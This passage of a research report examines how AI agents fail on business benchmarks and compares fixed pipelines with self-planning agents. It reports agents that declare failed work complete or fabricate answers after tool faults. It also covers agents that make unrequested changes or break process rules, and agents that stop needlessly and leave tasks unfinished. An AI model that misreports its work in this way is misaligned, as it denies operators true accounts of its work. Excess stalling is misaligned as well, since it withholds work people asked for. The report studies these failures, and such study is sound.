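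GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern. GPT-5.4 averaged 77.0% and completed all ten versions of 45.5% of the types, while Gemini averaged 78.5% and completed all ten versions of 33.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged not much less, 73.3%, but completed all ten versions of only three of the 33 types (9.1%). If its failures had been spread evenly across types, that figure would have been 4.5%, so Sonnet's failures were scattered over almost all types of work. This would have made it far harder to choose suitable jobs for Sonnet.

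Reliability varied with the kind of operation. Terminal agents completed all ten versions of 69.4% of the task types that involved ordering from the catalogue and 55.0% of those that involved filling in a form. They did so for none of the task types that required reading or calculating a value shown on screen, such as a figure in a dashboard chart. Given these results, a company could reasonably automate equipment orders first and keep an employee on the monthly dashboard figures.

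Some failures had more to do with the agent's tools than with the model. One type of task requires an administrator to act as another user, which depends on data stored in the web browser. Terminal agents failed every such task with all four models, while agents that used a browser succeeded 95% of the time.

These success rates may be slightly too high, because the automatic checks looked only for the requested result and ignored other changes. Bechard and colleagues searched the run records for such changes. On tasks that asked only for information, terminal agents tried to change something in nine of 465 runs (1.9%). In one task, the user wanted to read the access code for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the code. On two of 200 tasks that asked for a single new record, the agent created two, and one of those runs still counted as a success.

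### Long payment tasks

BizAgentBench tasks are many times longer. The reference solutions average 111.8 tool calls, and the agent has to work with 789 documents and 601 business tools. Some of the documents are out of date, and others apply to a different country or product. The order of events matters too. In one delivery task, the priority booking window closes before the warehouse confirms that the goods are ready, so an agent that waits for the confirmation misses the first deadline.

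In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 64.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%, well ahead of the other models. GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each succeeded in 43.3% of 150 runs, and the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none.

GPT-6 Sol completed 40.0% of the tasks in all three of its runs. If it had the same 61.3% chance of success on every task, that figure would have been 23% (0.613^3), so its failures were also concentrated in certain tasks. However, three runs give much less detail than Thinkingbox's 20. GPT-6 Sol could still fail more than half the time on a task it completed in all three runs.

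The best models failed mostly because they didn't finish the job. Opus 5 broke a process or protection rule in two of its 50 runs, and it followed the rules in every run where it reached its goals. GPT-6 Sol reached its goals but broke a rule in five of its 150 runs. Weaker models broke rules much more often. Qwen3.5-9B never finished a task, but it broke rules in 125 of 150 runs, which would make it dangerous to use on real accounts.

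### Larger professional projects

Agents fail most often on the Remote Labor Index. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the benchmark's 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

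*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The Decoder and *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5, slightly above the 15.8% the Center for AI Safety now publishes. Agents have improved quickly, but the best one still fails on about five projects out of six.

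The agents probably didn't fail for lack of time or tools. They had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude, and no client would have accepted it as finished work.

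The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, whereas in METR's software tests it fell. Agents could finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. How long a job takes a person is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do it, at least across such varied projects.

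Agents do far better on APEX-Agents, whose tasks mostly involve documents, spreadsheets and messages. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, professionals spent five to ten days building each set of files around a fictional project, then wrote tasks that could be completed with those files. An earlier version had 480 tasks. Version 1.1 has 80 for each of the three professions (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, 2026).

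In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with a pass@1 of 68.6%. By late October, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 82.4% (±4.3 points), followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5%. The top model's failure rate therefore fell from 31.4% to 17.6% in under two months. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists three runs per task, but Bennett and colleagues also report results over four.

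Consistency was lower here as well. In September, GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model, completing 56.3% of the tasks in all four runs. In some tasks, a model found the instruction it needed by searching the project's messages in one run but didn't search for it in another.

Neither project-based test covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that an agent could replace a professional from start to finish. A consultant also has to find out what the client wants and deal with changes halfway through.

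The results for these six tests don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and only those for APEX-Agents include Gemini 4. The newest models may well fail less often, but a newer model isn't always better at a particular kind of work. On Thinkingbox, for example, GPT-6 Astra had a lower average success rate than GPT-5.4. The simulated customer was a smaller version of GPT-5.4, and Li and colleagues can't rule out that this affected the results.

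### Why the rates differ so much

Differences between models explain only a small part of the range of failure rates. Claude Fable 5 failed on 2.3% of WorkBench tasks but 84.2% of freelance projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 11.7% of WorkBench tasks, 26.7% of ServiceNow tasks and 40.8% of Thinkingbox runs.

The number of actions an agent takes doesn't explain the results well, even though each action is another chance to go wrong. Opus 5 made about ten tool calls per run on Thinkingbox and succeeded in 66.5% of runs. If every call carried the same risk, it would succeed in only about 1% of runs on BizAgentBench, where even the reference solutions need 112 calls. It actually succeeded in 64.0%. Many BizAgentBench calls only look up records or documents, and an agent can usually repeat a failed search without harm.

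Long and conflicting policies probably make some tasks harder. The Thinkingbox shop has the shortest policy and the highest success rates. The insurer's tasks need barely more actions than the shop's, but its policy is more than twice as long, and Opus 5's success rate was 15 points lower. But five businesses are too few to separate the effect of the policy from other differences, and GPT-5.4 did well with the longest policy. Li and colleagues suggest that models may do better at the shop simply because they are more familiar with ordinary shopping.

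Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of policies more directly by giving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the right documents at the start. Its success rate on the 50 tasks rose from 43.3% to 50.0%. The agent still failed half of the tasks, so finding the right document was only part of the difficulty.

Putting everything the customer knew in the opening request, so that the agent didn't have to ask, made a much larger difference. Success rose from 43.3% to 70.0%, which removed almost half of the failures. WorkBench agents get all their instructions at the start, which may be one reason they fail so rarely. A company can apply this by having customers fill in a form with the order number, the fault and the outcome they want before an agent starts.

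Agents also missed information on APEX-Agents, where the files and messages often contain details that determine how a task should be done. Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of runs, although they had been told that useful information might be there. When Kimi-K3 did search, its pass rate on a task was 29.7% higher. This doesn't prove that searching caused the improvement, because the runs may have differed in other ways, but Bennett and colleagues believe that failing to search lowered both models' scores.

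The standard for success varies too. Thinkingbox requires every record to match the correct result, including details such as the status of a support ticket. The ServiceNow checks don't detect unrequested changes. The Remote Labor Index requires work as good as a paid professional's. APEX-Agents used to reward models for giving several alternative answers, but version 1.1 gives no credit for this. The new version's judge also rejects more correct answers, with a false negative rate of 8.0%, up from 5.3%, so some of the reported failures may be grading errors.

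The choice of tools had one of the largest measured effects on agents' success. When Bechard and colleagues gave agents a ready-made set of 83 narrow ServiceNow tools, success rates fell to between 11.5% and 18.5%. Of the 330 tasks, 210 required something that none of these tools could do. Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 11.5% of the tasks with those tools and on 72.6% with a single general tool that could send any request to the platform. A high failure rate in a company's own trial may therefore mean that the agent lacks a tool, which is much easier to fix than a weakness in the model.

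Limits on the agent's work can have a similar effect. Thinkingbox capped each response at 4,096 tokens and set the models' reasoning effort to medium, so it may understate what they can do. BizAgentBench set no limit on tool calls, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used an average of 191 per run, about 70% more than the reference solutions. Capping each run at twice the number of calls in the reference solution would have raised the model's failure rate from 56.7% to 73.3%.

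## What goes wrong in failed runs, and does the agent notice?

When a run hits a limit on tool calls, the harness records that it stopped early, so an employee can finish the job. A crash, a timeout, a refusal or a request for help leaves a similar record. A silent failure leaves no such record because the run ends normally, often with a message that the job is done. In the kettle refund, the case stays on a list of unfinished work if the payment service times out. But if the agent emails the customer about a $60 refund it never issued, the case closes, and the shop learns of the mistake only when the customer complains.

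### Why silent failures matter most

A workflow that fails more often can be safer to run unattended if its failures are visible, because employees can finish those cases. Suppose one workflow fails on 10% of 1,000 refunds, always visibly. Employees finish those 100 cases, and no wrong refunds remain. If another workflow fails on only 3%, but always silently, employees don't know to step in and 30 refunds stay wrong, even though this workflow has the better benchmark score.

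Ordinary software monitoring may not catch these errors. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed one personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. Users found roughly 70% of its silent failures by looking at the output, while the tests and health checks showed nothing wrong during most incidents. In the most dangerous cases, the model turned an error into a fluent, plausible message for the user. The share of failures found by users could be quite different in another system.

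An agent can also write code that passes its tests but is insecure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs from seven coding-agent frameworks and confirmed 170 of these silent failures.

### How often failed runs look finished

*FrontierChallenge* (Apodex Team, 2026) tests 12 models once each on 97 scientific workflows. In one, the agent measures wound healing in 18 microscope images and delivers a script, two tables, two plots and a report. The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, completed 20 tasks each (20.6%), and the worst completed 3.1%. Average scores, which give credit for partial work, were much higher, from 67.5 to 87.9 out of 100. On six electrochemistry tasks, the best model averaged 94.9, but no model completed any of them.

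Ten of the models ran in Claude Code, a harness made by Anthropic, and failed in 849 of 970 runs. In 75.5% of these failures, the final message included a claim that the work was complete, as did 90.1% of the final messages from successful runs. So only 14.5% of the runs that claimed completion had succeeded, compared with 12.5% of all runs.

The pass mark was strict, so some of these claims came from runs that had missed only a detail. Even among runs that scored below 50, 61.2% ended with completion language. The test searched for particular words, so it might also have caught messages in which the agent said it had finished only part of the job.

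EngiWorld, a benchmark of professional engineering software, has a clearer signal because the agent must formally declare that it has finished or failed. Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *EngiWorld*, ran seven models on 306 tasks and recorded how the runs with a score of zero had ended:

| Model | Failed runs | Declared completion | Hit turn or time limit | Declared failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
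| GPT-5.6 Sol | 186 | 162 (87%) | 24 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 167 | 124 (74%) | 41 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 230 | 126 (55%) | 94 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 224 | 90 (40%) | 133 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 224 | 87 (39%) | 131 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 254 | 68 (27%) | 155 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 221 | 55 (25%) | 165 | 1 |

The two strongest models had the fewest failures, but they declared most of their failed runs complete. GPT-5.6 Sol never declared failure, and at least 57% of the runs it declared complete scored zero. A company that accepted every declared completion would have received 162 worthless designs from GPT-5.6 Sol and 68 from Qwen3.8 Flash, the weakest model. The lower number doesn't show that Qwen3.8 Flash is better at reporting failure, because most of its failed runs ran out of turns, and some of them might also have ended in a false claim if they had continued.

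In customer service, the share of failures that are silent, meaning the agent claims to have done the job, seems to depend heavily on the setting. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on the successor to τ-bench. In the 1,730 failed runs, the agent falsely claimed success in 36% and admitted failure or handed the task over in 44%; the rest were unclear. False claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may discourage false claims, but telecom was the only domain that had it and also differed from the others in other ways.

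The share also ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani sorted the closing messages by their wording, and a manual check of 200 messages confirmed 91.5% of the labels. The same study reports 75.8% for AppWorld, a benchmark of personal apps, but this figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o and leaves out 3,120 runs that stopped without reporting a result.

### What went wrong in a simulated workplace

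These benchmarks show how runs ended, but not always what the agent had done wrong. Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBuddy*, classified the errors of 17 models in a simulated company. The agent had to find an employee's outstanding tasks in emails, chats and documents, then carry them out. The grader compared the company's records before and after each task and gave the agent's own account almost no weight. Each model attempted the same 120 tasks three times and carried out the ones it found, 4,943 in all:

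| Outcome | Share of executed tasks |
|---|---|
| Full credit | 49.8% |
| Stopped to ask, or reported being blocked | 17.9% |
| Right target, but wrong or incomplete content | 15.0% |
| Wrong record, audience or channel | 10.2% |
| Claimed to be done, but made no change that counted | 5.3% |
| Wrong format, or misjudged whether the question had an answer | 1.9% |

In almost two-thirds of the failures, the agent neither asked for help nor reported being blocked. Few of these involved outright false claims. More often, the agent did real work but got some detail wrong, for example by sharing a document with a colleague instead of the three external contacts who needed it. An operator who checked only that something had changed would miss most of these errors.

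False claims were much more common with GPT-5.4 mini, occurring in 27.5% of its executed tasks. In one task, a colleague asked for an update in a particular notes document. The agent found an old reply in another thread, "Sent this over already", and recorded the job as done without opening the notes.

The table also leaves out tasks the agent never found. Across all the runs, agents missed 907 of 6,120 tasks (15%), usually on days when they found others. Missed tasks are especially hard to detect because there is no failed run to inspect.

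### Why agents don't notice

The most direct cause is that the agent doesn't check its work against the request. In one EngiWorld run, the agent cut a channel into the wrong face of a part, and in another it gave a mounting hole the wrong role. In both runs, the agent reported that it had met every requirement. Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee that an agent will check its work. In the false successes from Advani's study, Qwen3-Max-Thinking wrote much longer reasoning than the other models, but used it to explain why an action should have worked instead of looking at the records.

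An agent's check of its own work also fails if the agent has lost part of the request. In AutoBuddy, a colleague asked by chat for a list of failed computing jobs and mentioned that the answer should come by email. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself a summary of the task that left out the instruction to use email. It sent the correct jobs, reasons and error codes by chat, then looked up the records again to confirm them. The task scored zero because the answer had not gone by email.

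Giving an agent more of its history doesn't reliably prevent such losses. Gao and colleagues tested three models on 100 tasks, letting them keep the last 5, 10 or 15 turns of a run. Gemini 3.7 Flash improved with more history and GPT-5.6 Sol changed little beyond 10 turns, but Kimi K3's score fell from 26.2 with 10 turns to 20.1 with 15.

Sometimes the agent works from incomplete data that looks complete. WorkBench's search tools return at most five results, and their instructions include this limit. Styles and Miller found that when a search returned five calendar events, the model acted as if there were no more. With the same limit in the kettle example, a customer with seven orders might be told that the shop has no record of the kettle.

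The harness can cause the same problem by shortening a tool's output before the model receives it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined 11,189 tool results from one deployed system and found that the harness had shortened 3,827 of them. Across 742 calls with shortened results, the model received one field 4.7% of the time and another 99.3% of the time. It helps when the harness tells the agent how to recover the missing text. In coding runs examined by *TurnCost* (2026), agents narrowed their next search 76.9% of the time after a cut with such instructions and 44.0% of the time after a cut without them.

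### When tools fail

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced nine kinds of tool fault to see how agents would react. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 30 tasks with files, databases and web services. Across 2,100 runs, the agents recovered and gave the right answer 45.6% of the time, admitted failure or gave no result 37.1% of the time, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact 17.3% of the time. The last share ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

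The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents gave a false answer in 38.3% of runs. In one of these runs, the agent received half the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. When the system denied access to a file, agents gave a false answer in 15.3% of runs and admitted failure in 78.1%. Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying mechanism "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts bad data the first time it arrives and bases its answer on it.

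*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper divide with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each task asked for one value, such as an account balance, and the tool never supplied a usable one. The model never misled the user in 172 trials with a typical company prompt when the tool reported an error. But when the tool reported "ok" and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", the model misled the user in 45.3% of 86 trials, by giving a false answer or inventing a reason for withholding one.

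Cut-off data caused few false answers in this test (3.5%), in contrast to Kaynar and colleagues' results. This is probably because the single value was visibly missing, whereas half a table of sales still adds up to a believable total. Explicit errors help protect the user but don't always prevent a wrong answer, and the two studies' results also differ on how well they work. Kaynar and colleagues' tasks had several steps and other data to draw on, which gave agents more material for a wrong answer after a denial.

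Tool errors alone are a poor predictor of whether a run will fail. In FrontierChallenge, 94.2% of successful Claude Code runs had at least one tool error, compared with 80.7% of failed runs. Most failures on Thinkingbox also involved a tool error, but the outcome depended on whether the agent recovered from it.

### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

An agent may notice that something is wrong and still give an answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) examines services that ignore part of a request but report success. For example, if an agent asked a shop's database how many kettles were returned and the database ignored a misspelt product filter, it would give the total for all products. Of 15 public research services, 11 had at least one fault of this kind, and some counts were up to 691 times too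 high.

In a test with simulated services, some runs had a fault that nothing in the service's response revealed. Seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of those runs, and three GPT-5.6 models did so in 70.2%. An agent could find the fault only by sending further queries and comparing the totals, so these rates don't show that the models were careless.

More worryingly, the open-weight models still gave a wrong count in 70.1% of runs when the harness told them that a result had failed a consistency check. Their output reflected the warning. Their average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 in runs without faults, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. An operator who read only the count would miss these signs of doubt.

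A short instruction allowing the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning to 18.2%, so the models had erred partly because they treated a number as the only acceptable reply. The effect varied widely between models, and some were still wrong in up to 59% of runs.

### Failures between agents and between applications

The best-known classification of agent failures comes from systems in which several agents share a job, for example with one writing code and another reviewing it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) closely studied 150 run records and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups, which they called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Faults in the system's design, such as agents repeating steps or losing the conversation history, made up a little over two-fifths of failures. Poor coordination between agents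 made up about a third, and missing or faulty verification somewhat over a fifth.

To test the categories, three people independently labelled 15 records. They agreed closely (kappa 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A language model then labelled more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks, so the exact proportions depend on its judgement. Using a different set of categories, Kaynar and colleagues found that two model judges chose the same kind of failure for only 67% of runs (kappa 0.58), but agreed on 94% when they only had to decide whether an answer was correct, false or an honest failure.

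*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) changes MAST's list of failures for agents that act for different people and keep their own private information. Three of MAST's failures, including lost conversation history, don't arise among these agents because those failures require a shared process, and other failures appear that MAST doesn't include. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found problems with tools or evidence in 1,430 run records. In 300 of those records, agents ignored a relevant result or didn't share it with the agents that needed it. They misread a tool's output in only 14.

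A single agent can have similar trouble when it moves work between programs. On EngiWorld tasks that required several applications, only six of 168 runs succeeded. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale when the agent imported it into the next program. In another, a table of circuit-board measurements had the wrong column name, so the next program couldn't use it. Gao and colleagues also tested four of these tasks in a freer version that let the models choose their software and required no intermediate files. All 28 runs of the original tasks had failed, but 13 of 28 runs of the freer version succeeded. Fewer handoffs probably explain much of the gain, though the grader also had fewer files to reject.

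### Agents that stop too often

An agent can avoid silent errors by asking a person whenever it is unsure, but this can leave many tasks unfinished when nobody is there to answer. In AutoBuddy, GPT-6 Luna stopped to ask or reported being blocked on 55.1% of the tasks it attempted, compared with 41.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 7.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol found more of the outstanding tasks than any other model but came seventh overall, largely because it left so many of them unfinished.

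Some of the questions were unnecessary. On three tasks that asked for a summary of a risk ledger, GPT-6.1 Sol stopped to ask a question in every run, while Opus 5.5 got full marks in all nine of its runs. Other questions were easier to understand. A colleague sent GPT-6 Luna two requests on the same day, one to send all unsent invoices of $1,500 or more and one to send all unsent invoices that were overdue. The agent took these for conflicting versions of one rule, asked which to follow, and sent no invoices because no one was there to reply. It should have carried out both requests, but an employee might have asked the same question before sending invoices that couldn't be taken back.

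The caution may also have prevented errors. GPT-6.1 Sol lost an average of 0.46 points per task, where a completed task is worth 1 point, but only about 0.13 points were lost for reasons other than stopping. Each of the five highest-scoring models lost at least 0.17 points for other reasons, such as missed tasks and wrong content. A company with an employee available to answer questions might therefore prefer GPT-6.1 Sol despite its lower overall score.

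Whether an agent should ask depends on what a mistake and a delay would cost. If the agent has a probability q of acting wrongly, a mistake costs L and waiting for an answer costs D, asking pays when

q × L > D

Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $9 and an employee's answer costs $2. The agent should ask if its chance of error is above 22%. If nobody will answer, asking leaves the refund unpaid. When that would cost the shop more than $9, for instance because the customer would shop elsewhere, the agent should decide without asking, however likely it is to be wrong. The agent also needs a good estimate of its chance of error, but the Princeton study found that agents' confidence ratings are poor at separating their right answers from their wrong ones.

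An agent that waits also has to resume the job later. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long-term personal assistants, describes an agent that put off a consultation because of a temporary obstacle and never returned to it, although there was still time before the deadline. Another agent, based on a Qwen model, guessed that a record was missing and left itself a note to try again when the record arrived. The task didn't require that record, and the agent was still waiting for it on day 24.

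## Do fixed pipelines fail less than agents that plan for themselves?

A fixed pipeline doesn't skip steps, because ordinary code runs them in order. Whether it fails less often overall depends on the model and the task. In published comparisons, fixed steps tend to help weaker models and to suit tasks whose steps are known in advance. Stronger models sometimes do as well or better when they choose the steps themselves.

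### The case for fixing the steps

Code runs loops, branches and stopping rules exactly as written, while an agent can skip or repeat a step. Qi and colleagues argue that a better prompt or a stronger model makes these mistakes less common but can't rule them out.

Qi and colleagues give the example of a list of rules for an agent that adds features to a program. Some rules cover style, such as how to name functions, and others cover order, such as running an automatic style check before saving any change. They report that agents stop following the rules about order first, because those rules require keeping track of the current stage. In a pipeline, code runs the style check every time, so the rule doesn't have to be in the model's instructions.

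Fixed steps also limit the number of model calls. The refund pipeline makes two per request, so the shop knows roughly what each request will cost to process and how long it will take. An agent might make three calls or thirty. A harness can cap the number of calls, but a run that hits the cap leaves the job unfinished.

Developers can also test each step alone. The shop could run 1,000 old messages through step 1 and compare the labels with those an employee chose, then test the refund arithmetic separately. If a refund is wrong, the saved output of each step shows where the error began.

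However, fixing the order of steps in code only prevents the model from skipping steps or taking them in the wrong order. Suppose the model misreads 5% of messages in either design. If the agent also skips a necessary step in 0.1% of runs, it fails 5.1% of the time and the pipeline fails 5% of the time, a difference that hardly justifies the effort of building a pipeline. If the agent skips a step in 10% of runs, it fails 14.5% of the time, and the pipeline is far better. The argument for a fixed pipeline therefore depends on how often current agents skip or misorder steps.

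Qi and colleagues offer some evidence from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. They put Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside a loop written in code, and it completed 93.5% of web browser tasks, 80.0% of tasks involving several applications and 100% of operating-system tasks. The public leaderboard lists 78.5%, 60.2% and 91.7% for the same model without their loop. The gains are large, but this wasn't a controlled test, because Qi and colleagues took the leaderboard scores as published. They also report only the three areas their system targets.

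### The case against

The designer of a fixed pipeline has to foresee every path. Suppose the first step of a shop's refund pipeline has a model label the reason for each request as "faulty" or "unwanted". A customer writes that a kettle never arrived, although the courier's record shows it was delivered last week. If the model returns anything other than those two labels, the code stops and an employee can take over. If it picks "faulty" because the customer seems to deserve a refund, the remaining steps run without error and the shop refunds $60 for a parcel that may be with a neighbour. An agent could have checked the tracking record or asked the customer for more details.

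Even an ordinary procedure can have many possible routes. The insurance-claims flowchart in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) has 55 boxes and 2,381 routes from start to finish, not counting loops. A developer who can test every box would still struggle to test all of those routes.

A designer can add an "other" branch that sends unusual cases to an employee. This makes some silent failures visible, provided the model recognises that a case is unusual. Employees get more work as requests become more varied. Qi and colleagues accept that an agent may be better suited to exploratory work without known stages, such as open-ended research.

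### What an output format guarantees

Code can use a model's output only if it arrives in the expected format. Software can enforce the format through constrained decoding, which stops the model from choosing any token that would break it. In the refund pipeline, the model could then produce only a record with an order number, an item and one of the two permitted reasons. Alternatively, the software can check the finished output and reject it if a field is missing.

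Both methods guarantee that the output has a valid structure, but not that its content is true. Order number 4417 fits the format even if the real number is 4471. A strict format can even force an error, because a model that must choose between "faulty" and "unwanted" can't report that the parcel never came. A model that names its next action in a fixed format can also choose the wrong action. Qi and colleagues point out that a perfectly formed instruction can still skip a step.

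Developers can add rules that reject implausible values. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow that extracts a patient's blood-sugar measurement from clinical notes before an insurance decision. If the value isn't between 3 and 20, the code sends the case to a person. But if the notes give 6.1 and the model writes 8.1, the value passes because it is within that range.

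### Model calls inside fixed steps

Researchers have tested designs that leave different amounts of the work to a model. The refund pipeline leaves quite a lot, because it makes a new model call for every customer. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) built pipelines like this by hand for 19 tasks, including questions about company accounts, medical records and travel plans. They then gave an agent the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. On average, the pipelines were right 64% of the time and the agent 56%. The pipelines cost $0.70 per 100 tasks, and the agent cost $1.66.

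Two tasks account for just over half of the gap. The pipeline scored 75% on the company accounts, compared with the agent's 32%, and 50% on tax calculations, compared with the agent's 15%. Across the other 17 tasks, the pipeline averaged 64% and the agent 60%. The agent did better on seven tasks, including the retail half of τ-bench, where it scored 56% and the pipeline 52%.

The comparison also favoured the pipelines. The researchers spent about six weeks building and tuning them on practice data, while the agent ran with a default prompt. Many of the agent's tool calls failed because it wrote them incorrectly, a mistake the newest models rarely make.

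Dividing a task into steps can also lower scores. On simple questions about a table of penguins, a single model call with no tools scored 93%, compared with 72% for the agent and 63% for the pipeline. The single call also beat both designs on two other tasks.

The customs system built by Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues is a good case for seeing where a pipeline's errors arise. Take a self-adhesive plastic film that protects phone screens. The system processes it in six stages:

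1. A model extracts the material, form and use from the description.
2. A search finds about 40 possible four-digit tariff headings.
3. A model cuts these to about ten by comparing their titles with the product.
4. A model reads the legal notes for the remaining headings and keeps three.
5. A model picks the six-digit code within the chosen heading.
6. A model ranks the final candidates and quotes the rules that support them.

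At stage 4, the rules show that self-adhesive plastic film has its own heading, which takes priority over the catch-all heading "other articles of plastics". According to Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, a model given only the description often chooses the catch-all.

They tested the system on 632 products with the model Qwen3.6-plus. Its first choice differed from the published answer for 25.0% of products at four digits and 35.8% at six. They traced each of the 158 four-digit errors to a stage:

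| What happened to the correct heading | Errors |
|---|---|
| The search didn't find it (stage 2) | 35 |
| The first shortlist left it out (stage 3) | 3 |
| The second shortlist left it out (stage 4) | 16 |
| The second shortlist kept it but ranked another higher (stage 4) | 102 |
| The final ranking replaced it (stage 6) | 2 |

In the 35 search failures, stage 2 missed the correct heading, and the fixed order meant that later stages could only choose among wrong ones. An agent could have searched again. In the 102 ranking errors, the model had the correct heading and the notes but ranked another heading higher. The fixed order doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, but it lets developers see which stage to improve.

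Some of the published answers may be wrong. A customs expert reviewed the 226 six-digit mismatches with help from a second model. The rules supported the system's code in 96 cases and the published code in 34. Another 83 cases were open to dispute, and 13 had faulty data. Counting the 96 and the 13 as correct would raise six-digit accuracy from 64.2% to 81.5%. The paper gives 85.8%, which doesn't match its counts. The review covered only mismatches, so it couldn't find products for which the system and the published answer gave the same wrong code. The researchers also didn't test an agent on the same measure, so the results don't show whether fixed stages are more accurate than free planning on this task.

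### A plan made once

A designer can reduce the model's role further by having it plan the job and code carry out the plan. *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) gives a model a list of 25 ready-made components, such as "read a spreadsheet", "sort" and "save to a database". The model chooses the components and their settings. Software then checks the plan in seven ways, including whether every component exists and whether each can accept the output of the one before it. If the plan passes, the software assembles a program from the components and runs it without calling the model again.

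Harikumar tested this on 300 data-processing tasks and counted a task as successful only if all three runs passed. PlanCompiler used the small model GPT-4o-mini. The comparison models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each wrote a complete program for every task.

| System | Tasks failed | Total model cost |
|---|---|---|
| PlanCompiler with GPT-4o-mini | 22 (7.3%) | $0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 writing programs | 98 (32.7%) | $2.14 |
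| Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing programs | 113 (37.7%) | $18.39 |

In nine of PlanCompiler's 22 failures, the checks rejected the plan before anything ran, so an operator would have known about them. The other 13 programs ended normally but gave a column the wrong name. The model had counted rows with a database query instead of the component made for counting, and the checks don't examine the text of queries.

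Harikumar found a more dangerous version of this problem during development. The sorting component had a default direction, so a plan that omitted it passed the checks and could put the results in the wrong order. Making the direction compulsory fixed the omission, but a plan with the wrong direction would still pass the checks, and the code would execute it faithfully, as Qi and colleagues say of such designs.

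The test favors PlanCompiler because its counting component always names the new column "count", the only name the grader accepts. About 45% of GPT-4.1's failures came from choosing another name, such as "total" or "frequency". If the grader accepted any sensible name and those programs had no other faults, GPT-4.1's success rate would rise from 67% to about 82% and PlanCompiler's from 93% to 97%, shrinking the gap from 25 points to 15.

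The competing models weren't agents either, because each wrote its program in one attempt and couldn't run it, read the error message and try again. Even so, Sonnet 4.6 completed 45 of the 50 tasks that saved data to a database and read it back, while PlanCompiler completed 42. PlanCompiler also can't express many ordinary jobs, because its steps must form a single chain and no component can appear twice.

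### A workflow written once

PlanCompiler still calls a model for every new task. In Compiled AI, the system Trooskens and colleagues tested, a model writes the workflow once as code, and that code handles every later request. The model turns a written specification into a short function, which software inserts into a tested template. The result must pass a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run and a comparison with known answers before anyone uses it.

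With Claude Opus 4.5 as the author, this worked for 384 of 400 tasks that involve choosing a function and filling in its inputs. The other 16 (4%) failed the comparison with known answers. Generating the code took 9,600 tokens, while a direct model call takes 552 tokens per request. The number of requests at which the two designs cost the same is

n = 9,600 / 552 ≈ 17

For a million requests a month, Trooskens and colleagues estimate a cost of $555 with generated code and $22,000 with direct calls.

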